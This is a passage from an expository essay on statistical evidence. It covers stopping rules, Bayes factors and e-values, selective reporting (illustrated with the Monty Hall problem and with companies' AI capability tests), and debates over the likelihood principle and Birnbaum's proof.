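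Their remedy is to add the missing information to the data. Once the arrival times are in the log, the rule depends only on the log and is noninformative again. The evaluator could likewise ask to see the confidential report. Berger and Wolpert conclude that informative rules are rare in practice, provided that people record everything relevant. This includes reporting every attempt. An evaluator who starts again after a bad run and reports only the last one has a selection problem that no property of her stopping rule can fix.

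### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Ignoring the stopping rule seems to let a dishonest experimenter prove whatever she likes. Suppose she takes measurements with normally distributed errors and a known standard deviation *σ*, so that the average of *n* measurements has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. She wants to show that the true mean isn't zero, so she keeps measuring until the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An ordinary two-sided test would then give a p-value of .05 or less. Even if the true mean is zero, she is certain to reach this threshold eventually, because if she measures indefinitely, the average's distance from zero, in standard errors, will at some point exceed any fixed bound.

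In a version of this example on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, Error Statistics (2012), the researcher first reaches her target at measurement 169. Her likelihood function is then proportional to that of someone who planned 169 measurements from the start and got the same average, so a Bayesian has to treat the two results alike.

The statistician Peter Armitage published an early discussion of this example in 1961, and it came up in his well-known exchange with Leonard Savage the following year. Savage recalled that when George Barnard explained the irrelevance of stopping rules to him in 1952, he thought the idea was scandalous. By 1962 he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it.

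Mayo is among those who still think stopping rules matter. In a later post on Error Statistics (2025), she argues that a likelihood ratio measures only how well two hypotheses fit the data, not how reliable the method is. In her view, an experimenter who was bound to find an effect whether or not it existed has not seriously tested the hypothesis of no effect. She doesn't object to looking at the data repeatedly, but she wants the reported error probability to account for the extra looks.

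Berger and Wolpert reply that such corrections make the conclusion depend on what an experimenter was thinking. In their example, a scientist brings a statistician 100 measurements whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. When the statistician asks what he would have done if the result had not been significant, he says he would have taken another 100. To keep the error rate of that two-stage plan at 5%, the threshold must rise from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors, so his result no longer counts. He takes the second hundred and reaches 2.2 standard errors, but then admits that he would have continued again if his grant were renewed, so he can't tell whether the new result is significant until the grant is decided.

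Mayo calls this a caricature. She says that if a researcher planned 100 measurements and got a p-value of .02, it remains .02, whatever he might have been tempted to do after a worse result. Her argument is convincing if he would in fact have stopped at 100, but less so if he would have continued, because an error rate is a property of the whole procedure, and his included a possible second stage. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) conclude the same about a 50-patient clinical trial in *E-values as statistical evidence*. If the researchers' boss would have paid for 30 more patients after a promising result, the ordinary p-value is invalid even when the trial ends at 50 as planned.

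Stopping rules do distort some simple summaries. In an example from Berger and Wolpert, an experimenter stops if the first attempt succeeds and otherwise makes a second. The observed success rate is then too high on average by *θ*(1 − *θ*)/2, where *θ* is the true rate. If the true rate is 20%, the observed rate averages 28%. The posterior needs no correction, because updating on one success in one attempt doesn't mean concluding that the rate is 100%.

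### A limit on misleading evidence

The experimenter in Armitage's example can always reach 1.96 standard errors, but not always a large Bayes factor, the usual name for a likelihood ratio that may involve composite hypotheses. If a simple null hypothesis (the hypothesis under test) is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*, however long she continues.

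The proof is short when the data are discrete. List every log at which the Bayes factor first reaches *k*. Each of them is at least *k* times as probable under the alternative, $P_1$, as under the null, $P_0$. No two can occur in the same test, because the factor can reach *k* for the first time only once, so their probabilities under the alternative add up to at most one. Therefore

$$P_0(\text{factor ever reaches } k) = \sum_{\text{listed } x} P_0(x) \le \frac{1}{k} \sum_{\text{listed } x} P_1(x) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

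For example, an evaluator might hope to find strong evidence for a 20% success rate in a model whose true rate is 2%. Each success multiplies her Bayes factor by ten, and each failure multiplies it by about 0.82. Even if she tests for as long as she likes, her chance of ever reaching a factor of 20 is at most 5%, and in this case is about 2%. After a bad start she is very unlikely to recover. A typical run of fifty attempts at the true rate has one success and divides her Bayes factor by about 2,000.

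The bound also applies to the normal measurements if the prior gives positive probability to a mean of exactly zero. Suppose it gives zero a probability of one half and spreads the rest in a normal curve around zero, with ten times the variance of a single measurement. A Bayes factor of 20 against zero then requires an average 3.6 standard errors from zero after 100 measurements and 4.2 after 10,000, so the required number of standard errors grows as the experimenter collects data. If her average is three standard errors from zero after 10,000 measurements, the probability of zero has risen from 50% to 78%. Berger and Wolpert use these figures to show how much the analysis changes when zero is a serious possibility.

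### Flat priors and composite nulls

Armitage's objection concerned a different prior, which is uniform over all possible means. This prior is improper, meaning that its total is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. It gives a 95% posterior interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero therefore guarantees that the interval excludes zero, even if the true mean is zero. The bound doesn't rule this out, because the uniform prior gives no probability to a mean of exactly zero.

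Berger and Wolpert accept the calculation but reject the criticism. They argue that someone with a flat prior regards zero as no more plausible than any other single value, and that the data do support values near the average better. If zero is special, the prior should reflect that. They add that a Bayesian might take such an odd stopping rule as a hint that the experimenter suspects the mean is zero, and adjust her prior accordingly.

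This is a good answer for anyone whose flat prior expresses a real opinion. But many people use flat priors for convenience, and some of them think an effect of exactly zero is likely. A proper prior with no lump at zero gives weaker protection. If the true mean were drawn from that prior, 95% intervals would contain it 95% of the time under any stopping rule that is sure to end. They could still fail almost always when the mean is at or very near zero, because the 95% is an average over all the values the prior allows.

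Composite nulls cause a similar problem, because the bound holds for the prior-weighted average of the null's members, but an individual member can exceed it. Suppose "not dangerous" covers success rates of 2% and 10%, and an evaluator puts 99% of the null's probability on the 2% rate. She compares this null with a 20% rate. Her Bayes factor will exceed 20 if the model succeeds twice within the first nine attempts. If the model's true rate is 10%, this happens 23% of the time, although the model isn't dangerous by her own definition and the bound for the average is 5%. Models with a 10% rate mislead her this often because she gave that rate only 1% of the null's probability.

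Some exceptions involve improper priors. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, consider a test of whether a mean is zero when the standard deviation is also unknown. With a particular improper prior on the standard deviation, the 1/*k* bound holds whatever the standard deviation is, but only if the stopping rule doesn't depend on the units of measurement. For example, the experimenter may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20.

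### Priors that depend on the design

Some Bayesians do get different posteriors from three successes in twelve, because they choose their prior by a formula that includes the stopping rule. The best-known formula, due to Harold Jeffreys, makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well an experiment is expected to distinguish neighbouring values of *θ*. Each attempt contributes 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)). A fixed test has twelve attempts, while a test that runs until the third success has 3/*θ* on average. The two priors are therefore

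$$\pi_{\text{fixed}}(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi_{\text{third success}}(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying each by the shared term *θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹ gives posteriors with means of 26.9% and 24.0%.

This is consistent with the theorem on proportional likelihoods, because the theorem assumes the same prior for both observations and Jeffreys' formula gives a different prior for each.

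Such a prior is harder to interpret, since a success rate doesn't become less probable just because someone plans to stop at the third success. Hendriksen and colleagues also point out that an analyst can't apply the formula if she doesn't know the stopping rule when she chooses her prior.

Berger and Wolpert also give a general argument against letting the stopping rule affect an estimate, and it applies here. Suppose that a fair coin decides which of the two designs to use, and that an evaluator reports the posterior mean under the matching Jeffreys prior. A log of twelve attempts with three successes, the third on the last attempt, is equally probable under both designs. For such a log, she would report 26.9% or 24.0%, depending on the coin. If she always reported 25.5% instead, her expected squared error would be lower whatever the true rate. Someone who objects that no coin was tossed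 still needs to explain why the estimates should differ in that case.

The choice of design can legitimately affect a prior when it reflects what the designer knows. For example, a colleague who plans to wait for three successes may have reason to expect them soon. Her choice is then separate evidence with its own likelihood function, and readers should update on it once.

### What "handling optional stopping" means

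Bayesians often say that their methods can handle optional stopping, the practice of deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far. Hendriksen and colleagues found that authors meant three things by this. One is that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, as the factorisation shows. This claim requires that the stopping rule be noninformative and that the prior be chosen without regard to it.

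Another is calibration, which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested by simulation in 2014. Suppose an evaluator tests a large collection of models, half with a success rate of 2% and half with a rate of 20%, and stops each test whenever she pleases. Among the tests that end with a Bayes factor of 24 for the higher rate, about 24 in 25 will involve a model with that rate. This is because every log with that Bayes factor is 24 times as probable under the 20% rate as under the 2% rate, so the same is true of any group of such logs. But the proportions of the two rates in the collection have to match her prior. De Heide and Grünwald found in simulations that, for some widely used priors, optional stopping can make calibration fail badly at particular values of an unknown parameter.

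The remaining sense is the frequentist one, that the probability of rejecting a true null stays below a stated limit whenever the experimenter stops. The 1/*k* bound guarantees this for simple nulls but only on average for composite nulls, so Hendriksen and colleagues call the general result "semi-frequentist". They think the first two properties are reasonable checks for exploratory work. For a trial that will decide whether a drug goes on sale, they expect most researchers to want an error limit that holds for every member of the null, since few fully believe their own priors.

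The stopping rule also matters before anyone has data. The philosopher of science Andrew Backe argues that it affects an experiment's reliability, meaning how well the planned procedure can be expected to discriminate between hypotheses, and that both Bayesians and frequentists should therefore reject some forms of optional stopping. For example, the colleague should expect to need 150 attempts if the model's success rate is 2%, and her test will never end if the model can't break in at all. Her plan is therefore a poor way to find out that a model is harmless.

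### E-values

Chugg and colleagues propose the e-value, a measure of evidence that keeps the frequentist guarantee for composite nulls. It is the observed value of a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one under every member of the null. They explain it as a bet in which someone pays a dollar for a ticket that will be worth the e-value in dollars once the data arrive. If the null is true, she can't expect to make money, so a large payoff is evidence against the null.

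An e-process is the version of an e-value for data that arrive one at a time. Under each distribution in the null hypothesis, its expected value is at most one at every stopping time, so its probability of ever reaching *k* is at most 1/*k*. A sequence of ordinary e-values doesn't guarantee this, since an experimenter could wait for a large one and then stop.

When both hypotheses are simple, the likelihood ratio is itself an e-process. For a composite null, one method that Chugg and colleagues describe is to divide the likelihood of the alternative by the largest likelihood of any member of the null. In the example where "not dangerous" covered rates of 2% and 10%, two successes in nine attempts gave a Bayes factor of 21. That result is much more likely under the 10% rate than under the 2% rate, so the e-process divides by the 10% rate's likelihood and gives only 1.75. A model with a 10%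 rate now has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a value of 20. This protection requires more data. If the true rate is 20%, the e-process typically takes around 70 attempts to reach 20, while the evaluator's Bayes factor reaches it within nine attempts more than half the time.

This e-process also treats three successes in twelve alike under both stopping rules, because the 220 or the 55 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Other e-values don't have that property. Chugg and colleagues checked e-values against 21 criteria that different schools of statistics have proposed for a measure of evidence. No single e-value met them all, but they claim that e-values meet more of the criteria than any other measure that can handle composite hypotheses. They found that only some e-values satisfy the strict form of the likelihood principle, and those only partially. Whether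 anyone has to accept that principle is a separate dispute, centred on a theorem of Allan Birnbaum's.

They concede that the result depends on how the analyst chooses to bet, so two analysts with the same data may report different e-values. A low e-value is also hard to interpret, because someone who bets nothing gets an e-value of exactly one from any data. An e-value of 1.75 against "not dangerous" is therefore no reason to think the model is safe.

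## Selective reporting and the need to model how a result reached you

Readers can ignore a stopping rule when computing a posterior only if they can see every attempt. People who read about an evaluation often see only a sentence, a chart or a recording that someone decided to release. Their evidence is that this source released this item, and the probability of that depends on both the model's abilities and the source's rule for choosing what to release.

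### The Monty Hall problem

The standard example is a puzzle about a game show. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers her door 2 instead. Most people think she has nothing to gain by switching, because the two remaining doors were equally likely at the start. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in 1990 that the contestant should switch, thousands of readers wrote in, and many mathematicians insisted that vos Savant was wrong.

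Her answer assumes that the host always opens one of the other two doors, always reveals a goat, and chooses at random if both have goats. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. What the contestant saw is therefore twice as probable if the car is behind door 2, which gives that door a posterior of 2/3. A host with a different rule could open the same door and reveal the same goat, but the posterior would change:

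| The host's rule | Likelihood, car behind 1 | Likelihood, car behind 2 | Likelihood, car behind 3 | Posterior for door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random if he can | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, and may reveal the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, preferring the lower number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

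Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, explains the preference for lower numbers by making the host too tired to crawl any further than he must. The host who opens a door only for a contestant who has already picked the car comes from Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*

In another of Rosenthal's versions, the host slips on a banana peel and knocks open a door that happens to have a goat behind it. Rosenthal's answer is 1/2, but *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* (2014) argues that this case is logically equivalent to the original. The second row of the table applies if the fall could have revealed the car, and the first row applies if something guaranteed a goat.

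Some popular explanations get the right answer without asking about the host's rule. One is that the contestant's door started with a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and still has it, because the host was always going to reveal a goat. The same reasoning fails with the tired host, because her door's chance falls to zero when he opens door 3. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis list more than 20 sources that rely on faulty shortcuts. They recommend asking how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis instead.

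*Updating Probabilities* (2014) traces the usual mistake to conditioning in a "naive space", which here contains only the three positions of the car. A "sophisticated space" also includes what the host would do in each case. The naive space gives the right answer under a condition called coarsening at random, which amounts to proportional likelihoods. Suppose a host who always reveals a goat opens door 3 with probability *p* when the car is behind door 1. Then "he opens door 3" has likelihoods of *p*, 1 and 0 for the three positions, while the bare fact "the car isn't behind door 3" has likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0. These are proportional only if *p* is 1, and the same comparison for door 2 requires *p* to be 0. A contestant who updates on the bare fact must therefore go wrong for at least one of the two doors, as *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) points out.

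### The requirement of total evidence

Fallis and Lewis say that someone who makes this mistake risks violating the principle of total evidence, which they cite from a 1947 work by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The principle requires people to base their probabilities on all their relevant evidence. A contestant who updates only on the goat leaves out the fact that the host chose to show it to her.

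Philosophers have disagreed about how to justify the requirement. Schurz (2025) reports in *The requirement of total evidence* that Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes argued in the 1960s that it follows from the axioms of probability. If someone is certain of a fact, conditioning on it changes none of her probabilities, so coherent probabilities must already take it into account. Schurz considers this insufficient, because real people estimate probabilities from whichever few facts they call to mind. Coherence also doesn't stop someone from lowering her confidence in a fact she dislikes.

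The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered with a short proof in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) shows that Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey had left one in an unpublished note.

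Schurz illustrates Good's proof with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Taking the umbrella is worth 3 units if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The expected value of taking it is −0.2, so she should leave it at home. If she learns that the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain rises to 95% and the expected value of taking the umbrella rises to 2.8. Checking the barometer can't lower her expected value, because she can ignore the reading. Here, checking raises her expected value because a fallen barometer would change her decision.

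The proof assumes that the evidence is free, and it doesn't require anyone to keep track of irrelevant facts. Peter Fisher Epstein, among other critics, has offered supposed counterexamples to the requirement of total evidence. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) replies that they are not genuine on at least one natural reading of the requirement.

### What one success is worth

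In an illustrative case, a reader wants to know whether a model's success rate *θ* is .1 or .01. An evaluator tells her that the model broke into a test network. How much this should move her depends on what she knows about the attempts behind it:

| What the reader knows | Probability if *θ* = .1 | Probability if *θ* = .01 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which succeeded | .1 | .01 | 10 |
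| At least one success in ten attempts | .6513 | .0956 | 6.8 |
| Exactly one success in ten attempts | .3874 | .0914 | 4.2 |
| Attempts until the first success, which was the tenth | .0387 | .0091 | 4.2 |
| Attempts until the first success, number unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Exactly one success in ten" is ten times as probable as "first success on the tenth attempt" at both rates, so the two results justify the same update. "At least one success" has a higher ratio because it allows for several successes, and two successes in ten would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 47.

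The last two rows describe the same test with the same stopping rule, but in one the evaluator publishes her whole log, including the nine failures, and in the other she publishes only her final attempt. That attempt was bound to be a success whether the rate was .1 or .01, so it rules out a rate of zero but doesn't help distinguish .1 from .01. If she also conceals how she chose it, a reader may mistake it for one success in one attempt and multiply the odds of .1 against .01 by 10.

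Both cases follow from a general formula. If *x* stands for a complete log and *r* for the report that reaches the reader, then

$$P(r \mid \theta) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,P(r \mid x).$$

The factor $P(r \mid x)$ is the reporting rule, the probability that the source would issue report $r$ after log $x$. If only one log could have led to the report, the sum has one term and the reporting rule cancels in Bayes' theorem, just as a noninformative stopping rule does. If several logs could have led to it, the rule determines the weight of each. The weights make no difference if those logs have proportional likelihoods, like the ten possible orders of one success in ten trials. Otherwise the reader generally needs to know the rule.

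Yudkowsky gives an example in which a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. If he had resolved to report those flips only if the full results made a bias towards heads more than 98% probable, a listener who knows this should be more than 98% confident that the coin favours heads.

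A listener who knows the rule for selecting which flips to report can correct for it. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay, considers a listener who assumes the wrong rule. She may put the probability of a bias towards heads at 89% when it should be 6%. With enough flips, a reporter she wrongly trusts can convince her of almost anything. Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and he can truthfully report all of those tails while leaving out the heads.

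### Publishing only reassuring results

Suppose a company gives its model ten attempts and will publish the result only if all ten fail. The probability of ten failures is .904 if the success rate is .01 and .349 if it is .1. A published result therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of 2.6. The factor would be the same if the company published everything, because it was certain to publish ten failures at either rate. The policy does matter if the company publishes nothing, because a reader who knows that the test took place can then infer at least one success, which favours the higher rate by a factor of 6.8.

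The published result loses its value if the company can repeat the test and hide the failures. Let *q*(*θ*) be the probability that a single test is clean, meaning that it has no successes. If the company runs *m* independent tests and publishes one clean result whenever it has any, the likelihood of seeing a clean report is

$$P(\text{clean report} \mid \theta) = 1 - \bigl(1 - q(\theta)\bigr)^m.$$

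As *m* grows, this approaches one for every rate at which a clean test is possible, so the likelihood ratio between any two such rates also approaches one:

| Tests run | Clean report if *θ* = .01 | Clean report if *θ* = .1 | Ratio favouring .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .904 | .349 | 2.6 |
| 2 | .991 | .576 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.000 | .883 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.000 | .986 | 1.01 |

(The company's ten tests contain a hundred attempts. If it had published all ten and all were clean, they would have favoured the lower rate by a factor of about 13,800.)

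In the table, every test is of the same model. If the company tested ten different models, and the reader thinks their success rates are unrelated, she can accept a clean result for one of them without adjusting for the nine hidden results, because those concern other models. But if the models are versions of one system, she has reason to want the other results too.

Senn (2008) discusses a related paradox that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1994. Frequentists generally accept that choosing which part of a dataset to analyse after looking through it affects the analysis. Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian who has conditioned on all the data gets the same posterior for a quantity whether she chose that quantity before or after seeing the data. This doesn't excuse the company that hides nine tests of the same model, because its readers can't condition on data they haven't seen.

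### When the reporting rule is unknown

Readers rarely know a source's reporting rule, which makes it hard to model. *Updating Probabilities* acknowledges that people may not realise they need a sophisticated space, or know what it should contain, until a message arrives. A Bayesian can still treat the rule as a nuisance parameter, give it a prior and average over it.

In the Monty Hall problem, not knowing how the host chooses between two goats does little harm. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host always reveals a goat, opening door 3 with probability *p* when the car is behind door 1. Rosenthal shows that when door 3 opens, the posterior probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/(1 + *p*). A contestant who doesn't know *p* can replace it with its prior mean. If she thinks every value equally probable, the mean is 1/2 and she gets the usual answer of 2/3. Learning *p* could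 move her posterior anywhere between 1/2 and 1, but it would never give her a reason to stay with door 1.

The cost can be much higher for a capability test. Suppose a company reports a hundred attempts without a success, and the reader gives a probability *w* to the possibility that it would have issued this report whatever happened, for instance by discarding any attempts that succeeded. Otherwise, she assumes, it reports everything. If *w* doesn't depend on the success rate, her likelihood ratio for .01 against .1 is

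$$\frac{w + (1-w)(.99)^{100}}{w + (1-w)(.9)^{100}} \le \frac{1}{w}.$$

The limit holds because the numerator is at most one and the denominator is at least *w*. If the reader trusts the company completely, the ratio is about 13,800. It falls to 37 if *w* is 1%, to 4.3 if *w* is 10% and to 1.4 if *w* is 50%. A reader who starts with even odds and a 10% suspicion of the company still gives the higher rate a probability of 19% after a hundred failures, and her suspicion rises to 38%.

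More attempts don't necessarily help. With a 10% suspicion, 44 straight failures give a ratio of 6.2, which is higher than the ratio for a hundred. A model with a 1% success rate would usually succeed at least once in a hundred attempts, so the longer record looks a little too clean. (A reader who also considered a rate of zero would find it less surprising.)

*Robust Probability Updating* offers a method that doesn't require a prior on the rule. It treats the problem as a game against whoever chooses the message, and picks the update with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For Monty Hall, under a standard scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, the method again gives the remaining door a probability of 2/3. A contestant who always uses this probability has the same expected loss whatever *p* is, and any other policy does worse against a host who chooses at random.

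The method is less useful for the company's report. If the possible rules include one that always produces a clean report, the safest policy in this sense is never to update. That protects the reader from the worst source, but it also makes her ignore an honest one. Yudkowsky warns against a similar overreaction, in which people dismiss any unwelcome argument because someone selected it. Selecting a fact doesn't make it false, and a person who already knows the strongest arguments for her side has no reason to assume that there are more arguments to offset it.

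A company can reduce this uncertainty by committing, before testing, to publish every attempt and by letting an outsider check the logs. A reader might then lower the probability she assigns to selective reporting from 10% to 1%, and the same hundred failures would favour the lower rate by a factor of 37 instead of 4.3.

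## From equal posteriors to equal evidence: the likelihood principle and its critics

The evaluator who fixed twelve attempts in advance and the colleague who waited for a third success must reach the same posterior if they share a prior, but their p-values were .073 and .033. A statistician who works with p-values has no reason to think she has made a mistake, because the theorem on proportional likelihoods applies to people who update a prior, and she doesn't have one. Convincing her that the two results are the same evidence requires a further argument.

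### The likelihood principle and the law of likelihood

Several different claims go by similar names. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, separate three of them from the theorem about posteriors. The evaluators' results show how they differ:

| Claim | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem on posteriors | Two observations give the same posterior under every prior exactly when their likelihoods are proportional | With the earlier prior, both evaluators give the 20% rate a probability of 88% |
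| Likelihood principle | Observations with proportional likelihoods are equivalent as evidence | The two results are the same evidence about the success rate |
| Weak law of likelihood | An observation favours one simple hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first | Each result favours the 20% rate over the 50% rate |
| Strong law of likelihood | One observation supports a simple hypothesis over a rival more than another observation does exactly when its likelihood ratio is larger | Two successes in ten support 20% over 2% more than one success in four does (ratios of 20 and 5.4) |

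The theorem is mathematics, and a frequentist can accept it as a fact about how Bayesians update. The other three claims use words such as "evidence" and "supports", which probability theory doesn't define. A frequentist can consistently reject all three if she thinks the strength of evidence also depends on how often the procedure would mislead people. Likelihoodists accept all three but don't want to use priors.

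Some likelihoodists add that the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The statistician Richard Royall called a ratio of 8 "pretty strong evidence". The review *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) objects that such cut-offs look arbitrary and assume a universal scale for evidence. The law of likelihood is also limited to simple hypotheses. It is commonly extended by giving a composite hypothesis the highest likelihood of any of its members, but the same review points out that the result often isn't the likelihood of anything.

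### What a Bayesian has to add

A Bayesian needs more than Bayes' theorem to derive the likelihood principle. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, points out that the theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation, but not how much the observation confirmed it. Philosophers have proposed many measures of confirmation, including the posterior minus the prior. By this measure, three successes in twelve trials confirm the 20% rate equally under both stopping rules, because they raise its probability from 20% to 88% either way.

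Another measure of confirmation is the probability of the hypothesis given the observation minus its probability given that the observation did not occur. By that measure, the result confirms the 20% rate by .72 in the fixed test and .69 in the colleague's. The observation is four times as probable in the fixed test, so ruling it out changes the probabilities more. Someone who uses this measure can update exactly as other Bayesians do and still reject the likelihood principle.

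Steel therefore adds a premise, the practical relevance principle. Under this principle, two observations confirm a hypothesis equally if learning one instead of the other could never affect a decision that depends on that hypothesis. Equal posteriors lead a Bayesian to the same decisions, so observations that produce equal posteriors must confirm the hypothesis equally, which rules out the second measure.

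This argument assumes that the utilities don't depend on which observation occurred, unlike those of the drug regulator who worried about rewarding a trial design. Steel replies that none of the proposed measures takes such effects into account. The argument also assumes that people become practically certain of what they learn. Someone who only half believes a test report also has to consider how probable the hypothesis is if the report is false, and that probability can differ between two reports with proportional likelihoods. Steel answers that a doubtful report isn't yet evidence. A reader can also avoid the problem by updating on the fact that she received the report, since she doesn't doubt that she received it.

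People also use the name "likelihood principle" for the claim that an observation confirms two hypotheses equally if it is equally probable under both. Steel finds no compelling Bayesian argument for or against this version. Suppose an observation doubles the probabilities of two hypotheses, one from 20% to 40% and the other from 10% to 20%. It confirms both equally if confirmation is the ratio of posterior to prior, but it confirms the first twice as much if confirmation is the difference between them.

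Some philosophers prefer the difference measure because of the tacking paradox. Three successes in twelve trials are just as probable under "the rate is 20% and the Eiffel Tower is 1,000 feet tall" as under "the rate is 20%", yet it seems odd for them to confirm the longer claim as strongly. Steel notes that this problem can't arise when the hypotheses are rival values of the same parameter, as they are in most statistical work. He concludes that different measures suit different purposes, provided that equal posteriors always mean equal confirmation.

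### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published an argument for the likelihood principle that doesn't use priors. Many frequentists found both of its premises attractive.

According to the sufficiency principle, two outcomes of the same experiment provide the same evidence if a sufficient statistic, such as the number of successes, has the same value for both.

The conditionality principle concerns mixed experiments, in which researchers choose one of several tests at random, for example by flipping a coin. Under this principle, a result provides the same evidence whether they chose the test at random or planned to run it from the start.

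In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger defends conditionality with a story about two colleagues who measure identical samples with equally precise thermometers and get the same reading. John always uses his own thermometer. His colleague got to use hers by winning a coin toss, and would otherwise have used a much less precise one. John's reading is barely statistically significant, but he tells her that hers isn't, because her calculation has to include the toss. Most frequentists reject his reasoning, which would also require John to recalculate his own result if he had won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago.

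Birnbaum's proof links two separate tests by imagining a mixture of them. For the two evaluators, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose a fair coin decides which of their designs to use. The probability that it picks the fixed test and that three of the twelve attempts succeed is 110*θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹. The probability that it picks the other test and that the third success comes on attempt twelve is 27.5*θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹.
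2. The first outcome is four times as probable as the second at every success rate. If someone learns that one of the two occurred, learning which one therefore tells her nothing more about the rate. A statistic that merges them is sufficient, so by the sufficiency principle they are equivalent as evidence.
3. By the conditionality principle, each outcome is also equivalent to the same result in a test that the evaluator ran without tossing a coin.
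4. The results of the two separate tests are therefore equivalent to each other.

The argument doesn't require anyone to actually toss the coin, and it applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods. Anyone who rejects the likelihood principle therefore has to reject at least one of the premises. The principle also implies the premises.

In the lecture slides *Statistical inference*, Goldstein shows that a weaker premise can replace sufficiency. If the random device picks the fixed test with probability 1/5 and the other with probability 4/5, both outcomes have probability 44*θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹. Swapping their labels would leave every probability in the experiment unchanged. If evidence depends only on those probabilities and not on the labels, the two outcomes must be equivalent.

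Birnbaum himself continued to favour frequentist methods. In 1975 he called the likelihood principle a "monster" and blamed it on the way he had stated conditionality, as an unqualified equivalence.

### Restricting the premises

James Durbin proposed in 1970 that statisticians should condition only on facts that the minimal sufficient statistic preserves. In the evaluators' mixed experiment, that statistic merges the two outcomes and so loses the result of the coin toss. Durbin's rule therefore rules out conditioning on the toss, and step 3 fails.

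Savage objected that this makes conclusions depend on minute details. If a tiny flaw in the colleague's equipment made the two likelihood functions slightly different in shape, the minimal sufficient statistic would distinguish the two outcomes, and Durbin's rule would then allow conditioning on the toss.

John Kalbfleisch proposed in 1975 that the sufficiency principle should apply only within experiments that are not mixtures. This blocks step 2, but it also makes the evidence depend on whether an experiment physically has two stages, even if a one-stage experiment would give every outcome the same probability as the two-stage one. Gandenberger argues that this difference shouldn't matter. Suppose someone wants to learn the relative sizes of the regions on a spinner, and knows that the red regions together fill half of it. She could spin it once, or she could toss a fair coin to choose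 between a wheel with only the red regions and a wheel with only the others, each region doubled in size. Each region has the same probability under both procedures, so it seems that landing on it should give her the same evidence about the sizes.

Gandenberger's new proof uses this idea instead of the sufficiency principle. Write *L* for 220*θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹, the probability of three successes in the fixed test, and imagine a one-stage experiment with these probabilities (simplified here):

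| | First column | Second column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ½*L* | ½(1 − *L*) | ½ |
| Bottom row | ½(1 − *L*) | ½*L* | ½ |
| Total | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The top row contains the results of the fixed test at half their usual probabilities. Flipping a fair coin to choose the row, then running the fixed test if the top row comes up, would therefore give those results the same probabilities, so the top-left cell is equivalent to three successes in that test.

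A fair coin could equally well pick the column first. If it picked the first column, a simple experiment would follow that gives "yes" with probability *L*, so the top-left cell is also equivalent to that "yes". In a similar table for the colleague's test, the first column totals one eighth, and the top-left cell is equivalent to the same "yes". The two evaluators' results are therefore equivalent.

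The proof applies the spinner idea only to one-stage experiments, so Kalbfleisch's restriction doesn't block it. The full version splits the bottom-right cell in two, so Durbin's restriction applies only in unusual cases. A critic can still deny conditionality outright, or deny that the spinner's two procedures are equivalent, but both denials are harder to defend than the original restrictions.

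### Disputes about the inference

Other critics accept that the premises sound reasonable but question what follows from them. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, treats each principle as a set of pairs of results that count as equivalent under it. Conditionality relates each separate test to the mixed experiment, but doesn't directly relate the separate tests to each other. The proof requires the smallest equivalence relation that contains these pairs, which is built by adding every pair that a chain of equivalences connects. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) defines this relation formally.

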